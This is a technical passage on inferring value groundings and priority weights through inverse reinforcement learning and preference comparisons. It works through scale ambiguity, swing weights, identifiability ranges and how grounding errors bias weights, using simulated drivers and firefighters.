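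That grounding is not equivalent to the true one, but re-estimating the weights hides this because the new weights would reproduce all of the driver's choices. In a simulation, the researcher can apply the true weights to the learned scores and check whether the rankings stay the same, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with their fixed weightings. With real people, nobody knows the true weights, and good predictions of their choices don't show that the grounding is equivalent.

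The constant in Proposition 2 applies to a whole trajectory, not to each step. If a learned reward is off by the same amount at every step, the total error is larger on a trip with more steps. Suppose the city route has two stretches and the highway four, and the learned sustainability reward is 0.15 too low on each stretch. The city route's sustainability score falls from −2.0 to −2.3 and the highway's from −1.2 to −1.8. The highway's lead in sustainability shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, which puts the city route ahead overall under the true weights.

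Comparisons can't expose this error if all the trajectories have the same number of steps. In Firefighters every trajectory ran for 50 steps, so comparisons would not have revealed a constant added at each step. The constant would also have been harmless unless someone used the reward on shorter or longer episodes. Trips in Roadworld varied in length, but the network had no constant term, so the error could not arise. A researcher using a more flexible network should have the experts compare some long trips with short ones.

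### Why yes-or-no answers leave the unit open

If an expert only says which of two trips is more sustainable, and never makes a mistake, the answers reveal how the trips rank. Doubling the sustainability reward everywhere doubles every trip's total without changing the ranking, so the answers fit the doubled reward equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity in scale remains even with unlimited data. It also remains if the expert chooses between gambles, such as a certain trip against a coin toss between two others. These choices reveal how large one difference in sustainability is relative to another, but not the unit of measurement.

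Mistakes in comparisons can help reveal the size of the gaps in reward between options, for the same reason that vote shares can stand in for graded answers. Skalse and colleagues conclude that comparisons whose error rate follows the Bradley-Terry formula carry more information about the reward than perfect ones. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps in this way.

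Their version of the formula multiplies every score by a number β, which is higher for more reliable judges. If β is unknown, the answers determine only β times the gap between two scores. Setting β to 1 for every value can therefore distort the learned scores if people judge some values more reliably than others. The city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives it 57% of the votes when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If people judge travel time with a β of 2, the learned efficiency scores come out twice as large as they should. Efficiency then loses weight only because it is easy to judge, and the driver's weights come out equal, as in the second row of the table.

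Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used yes-or-no comparisons in their work on societies, with data on 388 Swiss train travellers. The networks that scored time, cost and comfort could output any negative number, so the value-specific comparisons did not fix the units of the scores. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to everyone, the grounding reproduced every value-specific comparison in all ten runs, and the average weights were 0 for time, 0 for cost and 0.99 for comfort. They suspect that these weights arose because they had let the model determine which route was more comfortable in 28% of cases. Comfort scores ten times as large would have reproduced the same comparisons, so the perfect match does not help in judging the 0.99 weight.

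### Ways of fixing the scale

Graded comparisons fix the unit in the sense that Proposition 1 then gives every value a factor of exactly 1. An answer of 0.73 means a gap of one point, whether the question is about comfort or fuel. In a simulation, the true rewards determine how large a point is. With people, someone has to decide what makes a one-point gap in comfort as large as a one-point gap in fuel. One could choose a reference pair of trips for each value and declare the gaps equal, but all the resulting weights would depend on that choice.

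Every value needs a rating scale with the same number of steps, or the value with the longer scale gets larger scores. A step from 3 to 4 must also stand for a comparable amount of each value, which fails when raters stretch the scale to fit the trips they are shown. If they always give the cleanest trip a 5 and the dirtiest a 1, the learned gap is the same whether those trips differ by one litre or by ten.

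Bounding a network's output limits how far the scores can spread. This helped in Firefighters because the bounds matched the true rewards. With real data, giving all values the same bounds amounts to assuming that the best and worst single steps are equally far apart for every value. Even if that is true, a network can use a tenth of the allowed range for one value and all of it for another.

Normalisation brings the inputs to similar scales. In Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divided fuel use, comfort cost and travel time by the largest value each takes on any path. The unit therefore depends on the map. A new scenic detour that doubled the largest possible fuel use would halve every sustainability score. Our driver's weights would move from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2, even though neither he nor his two routes had changed.

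### Swing weights and the range of the options

Decision analysts have known about this dependence on range for decades, because they commonly score each attribute from 0 for the worst available option to 100 for the best. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of someone choosing an apartment who values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If the rent cut is worth 10 points and the 10 miles are worth 50, each on its own scale, rent should get five times the weight of distance. If the available apartments differ by at most 10 miles in distance, those 10 miles are worth 100 points, and rent should get ten times the weight. When an attribute's range grows by a factor T, its weight before rescaling should also grow by T. This is the formula from the start of the section with T = 1/b, since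 stretching the range shrinks every score.

A swing weight takes the range into account from the start. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes the usual procedure. The person imagines an option with the worst available level of every attribute and picks the attribute she would most like to raise to its best level. She gives that swing a score of 100 and rates the other swings relative to it.

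For our driver, the imaginary trip is as slow as the highway and burns as much fuel as the city route. Improving the time is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to him and improving the fuel use is worth 0.8, so fuel gets 100 and time gets 75. Scaled to sum to one, his swing weights are 0.57 for sustainability and 0.43 for efficiency, although his original weights favoured efficiency two to one. Both sets of weights are correct, because the swing weights compare the differences between these two routes, while the original weights compare one point of efficiency with one point of sustainability.

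People find it hard to adjust weights when a scale changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt gave students three cars that did 30, 20 and 10 miles per gallon and also differed in heaviness. The experimenter gave mileage a weight of 0.667 and heaviness a weight of 0.333. The students then had to imagine an invention that doubled the mileage to 60, 40 and 20, while the mileage scores stayed at 100, 50 and 0. Each point now stood for twice as many miles per gallon, so the correct weights were 0.8 and 0.2. Of 34 students, 24 answered that the weights should not change. Eight changed them in the right direction, five of them to exactly the correct values. A second group, whose instructions required a change, did no better. Fourteen moved the weights the wrong way and only seven the right way, though Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt think the wording confused them.

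A student who was thinking about fuel use had some reason not to raise the weight on mileage, because going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons on a 100-mile trip, whereas going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. But the experimenter's scores were evenly spaced in miles per gallon, and given those scores the answer was 0.8.

Later studies mostly agree. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, by von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), found that people adjust their weights less than the theory requires. Monat reports their results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer (1995) compared ways of asking people for their weights. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when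 people had to state trade-offs.

Value learning avoids part of this difficulty because it infers weights from choices instead of asking people for them. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias in weights estimated by regression than in weights people stated directly as ratios. But the problem is likely to recur when people read the learned weights. Someone who sees a weight of 0.5 on efficiency will probably think of efficiency in general, not of a particular range, and so will a driver asked to confirm the weight.

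Monat would rather change the scales than have people adjust their weights. Each person sets the ends of the scale from experience, by naming a terrible price and an excellent one, regardless of what is on offer. In his example, three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. If the scale runs from the worst available price to the best, the $200 difference covers the whole scale, and the cheapest car wins although it is worst on everything else. If the scale runs from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score almost the same and the best car wins. On the narrower scale, the best car wins only if the weight on price drops below 0.5. Adjusting the weight fully for the narrow range would lower it from 0.70 to about 0.18, although the buyer's preferences have not changed.

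In a test with 42 people, all ranked the second car above the third under Monat's method, compared with 86% under swing weights. He designed the test around cases where scales based on the available options do badly, so it is weak evidence of how often such scales fail. His fixed end points would still suit a learned grounding, because a new road or batch of trips would no longer change the unit.

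### A check before ranking the values

Weights can be badly off while the choices they predict are fine. In another experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, only one of 40 revised weights was correct, yet the errors changed the best option in just three of the 40 cases. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor test of a ranking of values. Before reporting one, a researcher can do the following:

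1. Write down what one point means for each value, in minutes or litres where possible and otherwise as the gap between two named trips. If this can't be done for some value, leave that value out of the ranking.
2. Divide the larger of two weights by the smaller. The result is the mismatch in units that would make them equal. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 change places if the first score is too small by more than a factor of 2 relative to the second. Unless the way the scores were learned rules out a mismatch of that size, don't report an order.
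3. Retrain the grounding with a different number of training rounds, different output bounds and a different normalisation, and estimate the weights again. If the predictions hold up but the order changes, the order came from the settings.
4. Multiply each weight by the spread of its score over a fixed set of trips, and rescale the products to sum to one. For the two routes this gives 0.43 for efficiency and 0.57 for sustainability in all three rows of the first table, because any factor on a score cancels against its weight. Report these numbers together with the set of trips, since a different set would give different ones.

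## Inferring an agent's weights once the groundings are fixed

Once every value has a score with a fixed unit, the remaining task is to infer from an agent's behaviour how much each score counts for that agent. Behaviour may not determine the weights even when the scores are exactly right, and a simulation of drivers in Shanghai shows how far off the inferred weights can be.

### How Algorithm 2 works

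Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their procedure for this stage Algorithm 2. It adapts a 2015 method called Deep Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning:

1. Start with some weights between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each value's reward by its weight and add up the results. This gives a single reward for every state and action.
3. Compute the policy that this reward implies, which is the probability of each action in each state.
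4. Work out how often that policy would visit each state and take each action there, and compare this with how often the agent does.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Step 3 works backwards from the end of the trip. The worth of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the expected worth of the state it leads to. The worth of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions available in s, and the policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

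Transport researchers use the same recursion to model drivers who choose one road after another, as Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They don't have to list the possible routes, which are enormously numerous in a real network. But the method takes a lot of computing time, because every new guess at the weights means solving the planning problem again for each destination.

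The adjustment in step 5 is

w_i ← w_i − λ Σ ( μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a) ) R_i(s, a).

Here μ̂ is how often the learned policy visits a state and takes an action, μ is how often the agent does so, R_i is the reward for value i, and λ sets the step size. The sum over all states and actions equals the learned policy's average total score on value i minus the agent's. So if the agent's trips are more sustainable than the policy's, the weight on sustainability goes up.

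If the driver who weights efficiency at 2/3 and sustainability at 1/3 chooses with some randomness, as the formula in step 3 describes, he takes the highway 51.7% of the time, because its total is only 0.07 higher than the city's. If the algorithm starts from equal weights, the highway's total is 0.25 higher, and the learned policy takes it 56.2% of the time, which is 4.6 percentage points too often. With λ = 1, the update raises the efficiency weight by 0.014 and lowers the sustainability weight by 0.036. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights become 0.53 and 0.47, slightly closer to the driver's.

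The rewards are fixed, so the algorithm learns only one weight per value, or three in Roadworld. An algorithm that learned the reward freely would need at least one number for each of the 714 road segments. Three weights take less data to learn, but the algorithm can compensate for mistakes in the scores only by adjusting those weights.

### A simpler version for one-off choices

When an agent picks between two options and the matter ends there, nobody has to compute a policy. The Bradley-Terry model can take the two weighted totals directly, and the researcher looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this for the Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two connections nine times. They kept the weights positive and made them sum to one by writing

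w_i = exp(ω_i) / Σ_j exp(ω_j),

where each ω can be any number. Training then adjusts the ω's to lower the same cross-entropy loss as in the first stage, with y = 1 when the traveller took the first connection. Their program could also change the grounding in the same run. With the grounding held fixed, the method is close to logistic regression, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the differences between the two options' scores.

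The exponentials never produce a weight of exactly zero, so a small positive weight doesn't mean that someone cares a little about that value.

A more serious problem arises with people who choose reliably. Suppose our driver is perfectly consistent and we have only the two earlier trips that put his efficiency weight between 0.625 and 0.727. The loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.37, which predicts the wrong road for the second trip.

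This happens because weights that sum to one give totals that differ by only a fraction of a point, and the formula converts such small differences into probabilities near 50%. The true weights give the driver's two choices probabilities of 52% and 51%. A weight of 0.37 gives them 60% and 45%, and their product is slightly higher. The remedy is to multiply the totals by the reliability factor β from the discussion of units, and to estimate β along with the weights. When β is large, the best efficiency weight is about 0.68, which is inside the range that fits both choices.

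### What the simulations recovered

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on simulated agents whose weights they knew. In Firefighters, using the learned grounding, the algorithm recovered weights within 0.002 of the true ones for all six agents. For example, it recovered weights of 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose true weights on professionalism and proximity were 0.2 and 0.8. The learned value systems also ordered more than 99% of random pairs of trajectories correctly.

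In Roadworld, they simulated ten drivers with different weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies matched the drivers' behaviour exactly, with no difference in visits in any repetition. The weights were another matter, as four of the ten drivers show:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Random pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
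| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the algorithm gives sustainability a weight of 0.148. It also gives efficiency and comfort nearly equal weights, though the driver cares twice as much about efficiency. These errors don't come from the grounding, since the learned scores in Roadworld were almost identical to the true ones.

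Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. Each type of road in the simulation has a fixed cost per unit of length. A residential street costs 20 in fuel and 66.7 in time, and a primary road costs 12 in fuel and 14.3 in time. The primary road is lower on both, so shifting weight from efficiency to sustainability often leaves the best route unchanged. The residential street is more comfortable, with a discomfort cost of 1 compared with 30 for the primary road. Because comfort conflicts with the other two values, drivers' routes reveal much more about its weight. The inferred comfort weight was within 0.03 of the true value for nine of the ten drivers.

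Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. The Roadworld drivers always took their best route, whereas the Firefighters agents chose with some randomness. With that randomness, a small change in an agent's weights changes how often it takes each action, which the algorithm can detect. A driver who always takes the best route keeps taking the same one until the weights change enough to make another route best.

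The follow-up on societies contains evidence for this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained agents in Firefighters to maximise their reward under 50 evenly spaced weightings. Five of these weightings were enough to produce every trade-off on the frontier they found, where no policy does better on one value without doing worse on the other. Many different weights must therefore have led to the same results, even though the weights could be inferred almost exactly in the same setting when behaviour varied randomly.

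### What the recovered weights can support

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the weights that explain the same behaviour as a "behavioral equivalence class". Suppose an agent in state s takes action a when b was also available. If the agent is choosing well, its weights must satisfy

w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) now stands for the list of total scores, one per value, that the agent can expect after taking a. (Their version also discounts later steps.) Each such inequality cuts away the weights on one side of a line or plane. What remains after all the cuts is the set of weights that fit.

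If two sets of weights both explain the behaviour, so does any weighted average of them. In the last row of the table, the true weights and the recovered weights both fit, so this driver's routes are consistent with any sustainability weight from 0 to 0.148.

The set probably extends further. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that trips by the driver with no weight on sustainability averaged −6.798 on sustainability, −8.991 on comfort and −4.819 on efficiency, while trips by the driver with equal weights averaged −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819. Such close averages don't prove that the two drivers took the same routes, but it would be hard to tell from their driving which of them puts weight on sustainability.

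The recovered weights can therefore be used to predict the driver's routes on this network from any starting point. But they don't show that he cares about sustainability, because a weight of zero explains his routes equally well, or that comfort and efficiency matter about equally to him. Many sets of weights fit his routes, and which one the algorithm returns can depend on its initial weights, because the updates stop once the visits match.

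An accuracy of 95% on random pairs means that the learned value system misorders about one pair in twenty. Many of the trips in those pairs are poor ones that the driver would never take today, so the errors do no harm until a road closes or a toll makes his usual route expensive. Then a trip that used to be second or third best may become the one he takes. Tran and colleagues warn that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences", and that a reward which reproduces current behaviour may still fail to predict the response to a toll or closure. They also point out that testing a model on further trips from the same network, a test that the last row of the table would pass without error, measures only how well the model predicts on that network.

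### Observing choices where the values conflict

The best remedy is to find choices that pull apart the values in question. Roadworld's own road types offer one. Compare two roads of equal length:

| Road type | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |

The tertiary road is better than the unclassified road only on fuel, so a driver who gives sustainability no weight would never choose it if the rest of the trip were the same. One such choice would rule out a weight of zero, which no number of trips along primary roads could do. Choosing the unclassified road instead sets an upper limit on the driver's sustainability weight but doesn't prove that it is zero.

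Such choices may be rare in ordinary records. A researcher may have to look for roadworks or price changes that created them, or put people in a driving simulator. She could also ask people which road they would take, though this has the usual weaknesses of questionnaires. Whichever method she uses, she needs to plan around a particular trade-off. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples (2026)* gives the example of a robot vacuum whose route shows how it trades a longer path against distance from the furniture. Its route through an empty room would not show this.

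### Reporting the range of weights

When the available choices can't settle the weights, the honest result is a range. With two values, a researcher can work it out by hand. If a faster road gains g on efficiency and loses l on sustainability, it is worth taking when the efficiency weight is above l / (g + l). Each choice therefore puts the driver on one side of a break-even point. Here are five choices between a faster and a slower road:

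| Efficiency gained by the faster road | Change in sustainability | Road taken | Efficiency weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.3 | Faster | Any |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | Faster | Any |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | Faster | At least 0.29 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | Faster | At least 0.60 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | Slower | At most 0.73 |

Together they put the efficiency weight between 0.60 and 0.73, and the sustainability weight between 0.27 and 0.40. The first two choices don't narrow these ranges because the faster road also saves fuel. The last choice is the only one that a driver with no interest in fuel would not have made, so it is the main evidence that he cares about sustainability. Without it, the efficiency weight could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.

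In this example, the claim that the driver cares about sustainability is justified because zero is outside the range. The claim that efficiency has the larger weight is also justified if the two scores have comparable units.

The range also shows which predictions are safe. Suppose a new road would gain 0.4 on efficiency and lose 0.5 on sustainability. Its break-even point is 0.56, below the whole range, so he will take it under every weight that fits. A road that gains 0.3 and loses 0.6 has a break-even point of 0.67, which is inside the range. He would take it under some of the weights that fit and reject it under others, so the prediction would be a guess. His choice about that road is also the best one to observe next, because either choice would cut the range roughly in half.

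With three values, the range becomes a region, and a computer can map it by trial. Steps of 0.05 give 231 combinations of three weights. For each one, the researcher computes the policy, compares its visits with the agent's, and keeps the combination if they match. Reporting a few complete sets of weights from the edges of the region is better than reporting only the lowest and highest value of each weight, because separate ranges hide how the weights depend on each other. In Roadworld, for example, a high weight on sustainability fits only if the weight on efficiency is lower.

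Real people are rarely consistent enough for any combination of weights to explain all their choices. When none does, the strict region is empty, and the researcher can instead keep every combination that fits almost as well as the best one and report how much worse a fit she allowed.

Trial and error may not be practical for very large problems. *Reward Compatibility (2025)* shows that no method can efficiently estimate the full set of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour when there are very many states, even if the problem has a linear structure. Searching over only a few weights is a smaller task, but it still requires computing a policy for each combination.

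### From exact policies to a limited number of trips

In these tests, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built the agents themselves, so they could calculate the visits for Algorithm 2 directly from each agent's exact policy instead of using recorded trips. This is equivalent to watching an agent for an unlimited time from every starting point. The Roadworld weights were still ambiguous, so more data of the same kind would not have resolved them, and a limited record can only make the ambiguity worse.

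When drivers always take their best route, a record of their trips loses information mainly by leaving out starting points. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, some white and one grey. The agent's full policy shows that it dislikes grey enough to make a detour around it. A trip from one starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two could be equally bad. A trip from the top right cell, where the agent has to make the detour, reveals as much about the weights as the whole policy does. Similarly, ten trips between different places can reveal more about a driver's weights than a year of the same commute.

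Imperfect demonstrations can help too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator (2026)* cites earlier work in which adding demonstrations from less capable agents narrowed the set of rewards that fit.

For drivers who choose with some randomness, the problem is sampling error. Our driver takes the highway 51.7% of the time if his efficiency weight is 2/3, and a small error in that percentage causes a large error in the weight. After 100 observations of this choice, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.18, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.018 would take 10,000 observations. The near-perfect weights in Firefighters depended on having the exact frequencies, and a few hundred real trips are unlikely to give weights correct to three decimals.

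When a researcher estimates the agent's policy from data, the set of rewards that fit is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty beyond the range itself. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory (2024)* describes the distance between the estimated set and the true set as one of the main questions in this line of research. A researcher can check the effect of this uncertainty by resampling the recorded trips with replacement and computing the range for each sample. If the ends of the range vary a lot between samples, the record is too short.

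Another problem with records of real trips is that they show the route a driver took but not the routes he considered, as Tran and colleagues point out. If he has never heard of the highway, his trips through the city will make him seem indifferent to fuel, and recording more trips won't necessarily correct this.

The learned policy can help researchers collect better data. In their follow-up on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues kept questioning agents, using new trajectories from the program's current policies. A researcher with a range of possible weights could do something similar by computing the best route under the weights at each end and asking the driver to choose between the two.

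Before collecting real data, she can also test the method on simulated drivers. Tran and colleagues say that judging whether a method recovers preferences requires either interventions or data whose true parameters are known, and simulation provides such data. She can give the drivers various weights, simulate as many trips for each as she expects to record from a real person, and see how widely the recovered weights scatter. If simulated drivers with no interest in sustainability regularly come out at 0.15, she will know not to treat a 0.15 from a real driver as evidence of interest.

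## How errors in the groundings change the inferred priorities

The reward table for Firefighters, the simulated high-rise fire, makes it easy to follow one wrong score through to the weights. Suppose the fire's intensity is 4, people are still inside, and the firefighter knows the building well. In the table that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues publish, evacuating then earns 0.1 for professionalism and 1.0 for proximity, and containing the fire earns 0.8 and 0.2. A firefighter who contains the fire gains 0.7 on professionalism and gives up 0.8 on proximity. If we ignore what happens afterwards, this choice makes sense only when the professionalism weight w satisfies

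0.7w ≥ 0.8(1 − w),

so w must be at least 0.533.

Now suppose the learned grounding wrongly gives evacuation 0.4 for professionalism. Containing the fire then seems to gain only 0.4 in professionalism, so choosing it seems to require a weight of at least 0.667 on that value. A firefighter whose true weight is 0.6 would still contain the fire, but the second stage would rule out 0.6.

The same mistake does less harm when a firefighter evacuates. The correct score would imply that the weight is at most 0.533, and the faulty score raises this limit to 0.667. The wider range still includes the true weight. Overrating both actions by the same amount does no harm, because the choice depends only on the difference between their scores.

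Further choices sometimes expose the mistake. At intensity 3, evacuating earns 0.3 for professionalism, so the break-even weight is 0.615 and the firefighter with a weight of 0.6 evacuates. Here is what the two choices imply about that weight:

| Choice | Correct scores | Evacuation overrated by 0.3 at intensity 4 only | Evacuation overrated by 0.3 at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains at intensity 4 | At least 0.533 | At least 0.667 | At least 0.667 |
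| Evacuates at intensity 3 | At most 0.615 | At most 0.615 | At most 0.8 |

If the mistake affects only one situation, no weight fits both choices, so the researcher knows something is wrong. If the grounding misjudges evacuation everywhere, every weight from 0.667 to 0.8 fits, so the result looks consistent even though the true weight is outside that range.

### When one score contains part of another value

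Consistent mistakes of this kind have a simple general form. Let s be the list of an option's true scores and w the agent's true weights. Suppose the learned scores are Ms, where each row of the matrix M shows how one learned score combines the true ones. The fitted weights ŵ reproduce the agent's totals if ŵ · (Ms) = w · s for every option. That requires Mᵀŵ = w, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, so

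ŵ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ w.

A mismatch in units is the special case in which M is diagonal. Nonzero entries off the diagonal mean that one value's score includes part of another value. This can happen because experts let a trip's speed influence their judgment of how green it is, or because the fast trips in the dataset also happened to save fuel.

Suppose a driver weights efficiency and sustainability equally. The efficiency score is correct, but the learned sustainability score is 0.7 times true sustainability plus 0.3 times efficiency. The formula gives a sustainability weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and an efficiency weight of 0.29. The two routes from the driving example show that the totals don't change:

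| Route | Efficiency | True sustainability | Learned sustainability | Total from true scores (0.5, 0.5) | Total from learned scores (0.29, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.94 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.47 | −1.65 | −1.65 |

The predictions are therefore perfect, for these routes and all others, and no record of the driver's choices can reveal the mistake.

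The contaminated value gains weight because its learned score contains only 70% of the sustainability that it should. To give true sustainability its weight of 0.5, the fit has to raise the weight on the learned score to 0.71. This also gives efficiency a weight of 0.21, so efficiency's own score needs only another 0.29.

For the driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the same mixed score gives inferred weights of 0.52 for efficiency and 0.48 for sustainability. If efficiency made up more than a third of the learned sustainability score, sustainability would get the larger weight.

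Checking the grounding against value-specific comparisons may not catch this error. If the two values were independent and normally distributed across trips, with equal spread, the mixed score would rank 87% of random pairs correctly on sustainability. If the values instead had a correlation of 0.8, the score would rank 94% correctly, and the fitted weights would still be 0.71 and 0.29. Errors of this size are realistic, since the grounding learned from a fixed dataset in the follow-up on societies reproduced about 86% of held-out comparisons.

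This error is more likely to be detected in agents with extreme priorities. Fitting a driver who cares only about sustainability would require weights of 1.43 on the mixed score and −0.43 on efficiency, to subtract the efficiency that the score wrongly includes. A method that forbids negative weights can't do this and will mispredict some of the driver's choices, so it's worth running the fit once without that restriction. A clearly negative weight on a value that people have little reason to oppose, such as efficiency, suggests that another value's score includes some of it.

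### When a score is noisy

Some errors vary from trip to trip and have nothing to do with the true scores. Their effect is easiest to work out for a linear fit, in which the researcher observes the agent's totals instead of its choices. Let the true scores for two values have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The learned score for the first value includes random noise with variance σ², and the second score is exact. With unlimited data, ordinary least squares gives

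b₁ = λw₁

b₂ = w₂ + ρ(1 − λ)w₁

where λ = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + σ²).

If the values are uncorrelated, λ is 1/(1 + σ²), the share of the measured score's variance that comes from the true score. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) calls this the "classical attenuation factor". In this case, noise with a variance of 0.25 shrinks the first weight by a fifth.

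Correlation makes this much worse. If ρ is 0.8, the second score predicts most of the first, leaving a variance of only 0.36 unexplained. The same noise is large relative to that variance, so λ drops to 0.59. Part of the weight removed from the first score also shifts to the second, because the second is correlated with the first and has no noise. Equal weights of 0.5 become 0.295 and 0.664, or 0.31 and 0.69 after normalization to sum to one.

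For the driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the inferred weights would be 0.42 for efficiency and 0.58 for sustainability if the noise were in his efficiency score. If the noise were in the sustainability score, they would be 0.80 and 0.20.

Noise in a value's score lowers that value's weight, whereas the mixing in the earlier example raised the weight. A researcher who knows only that a score is imperfect therefore can't tell whether its weight is too high or too low.

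A good fit doesn't rule out noise either. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the fitted totals still explain 96% of the variance in the true totals. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the formulas already assume an unlimited amount.

The accuracy of a grounding gives a rough idea of how much damage to expect. If scores and noise are normally distributed, a score that ranks a share a of random pairs correctly has a noise variance of tan²(π(1 − a)). For an agent whose true weights are equal, the noisy value then gets these weights:

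| Pairs ranked correctly on the noisy value | Noise variance | Fitted weight, uncorrelated values | Fitted weight, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.106 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 85% | 0.260 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.528 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

An accuracy of 90% is probably good enough for many purposes when the values are unrelated, but if they are closely related, the remaining errors can make a tie look like a clear preference.

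The errors in a learned reward are usually at least partly systematic. A network makes the same error every time the agent takes the same action in the same state, so repeating that action in that state ten times adds the error to the total reward ten times. If the errors were independent at each step, they would partly cancel over a 50-step trip.

### The direct test

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues checked how much errors in the grounding matter by running the second stage twice for each simulated agent, once with the true scores and once with the learned ones. These are the results for Firefighters, with professionalism first:

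| True weights | Inferred with the true grounding | Inferred with the learned grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.001, 1.000 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.200, 0.800 | 0.201, 0.800 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.401, 0.601 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.601, 0.401 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.800, 0.201 |
| 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.002 |

The largest difference is 0.002, far too small to change the order of the two values for any of the six agents.

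This is good evidence that tiny errors in a grounding don't cause large errors in the second stage. It's a mild test, though, because almost everything else was right. The learned grounding ordered about 99% of random pairs correctly, and at that accuracy the noise formula predicts almost no change in the weights. The network's output range matched that of the true rewards, which kept the two values on the same scale. The agents did combine their values in a weighted sum, and they chose actions by the same formula that Algorithm 2 uses to predict them. The algorithm also had their exact policies, so there was no sampling error, and no expert could introduce errors about what professionalism meant.

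Neither simulation combined closely related values with a noticeably faulty grounding. The values in the other simulation, Roadworld, were correlated, which is when noise does the most damage, but its learned grounding was almost identical to the true one.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could have tested this with little extra work by adding errors of known size to the true rewards. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes similar tests in a different setting, using inverse reinforcement learning with deliberately flawed features. The method scored −131.84 with two redundant features and −130.92 with five, both better than a baseline's −153.21. But these scores measure how well the final policy performed, and can't show that the weights are right. If two features are copies of each other, a weight can be split between them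 in any way without affecting performance.

### What theory on wrong models of behaviour adds

Most of the theory on errors in inverse reinforcement learning concerns a different mistake, a wrong assumption about how people act on their preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a program can imitate someone using the wrong preferences if they lead to the right behaviour, but a researcher who wants to know what the person cares about needs the right ones.

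A faulty grounding also gives the learner a wrong model of how weights lead to behaviour. The learner assumes that an agent with weights w acts on the learned scores, but the agent acts on the true scores.

Seen this way, a theorem by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, carries over most directly. They bound the average squared error in the inferred parameters by

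(2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here the two sets are the agent's actual choice probabilities and those the learner's model predicts at the true parameters, and D is averaged over the states the agent visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the parameters change.

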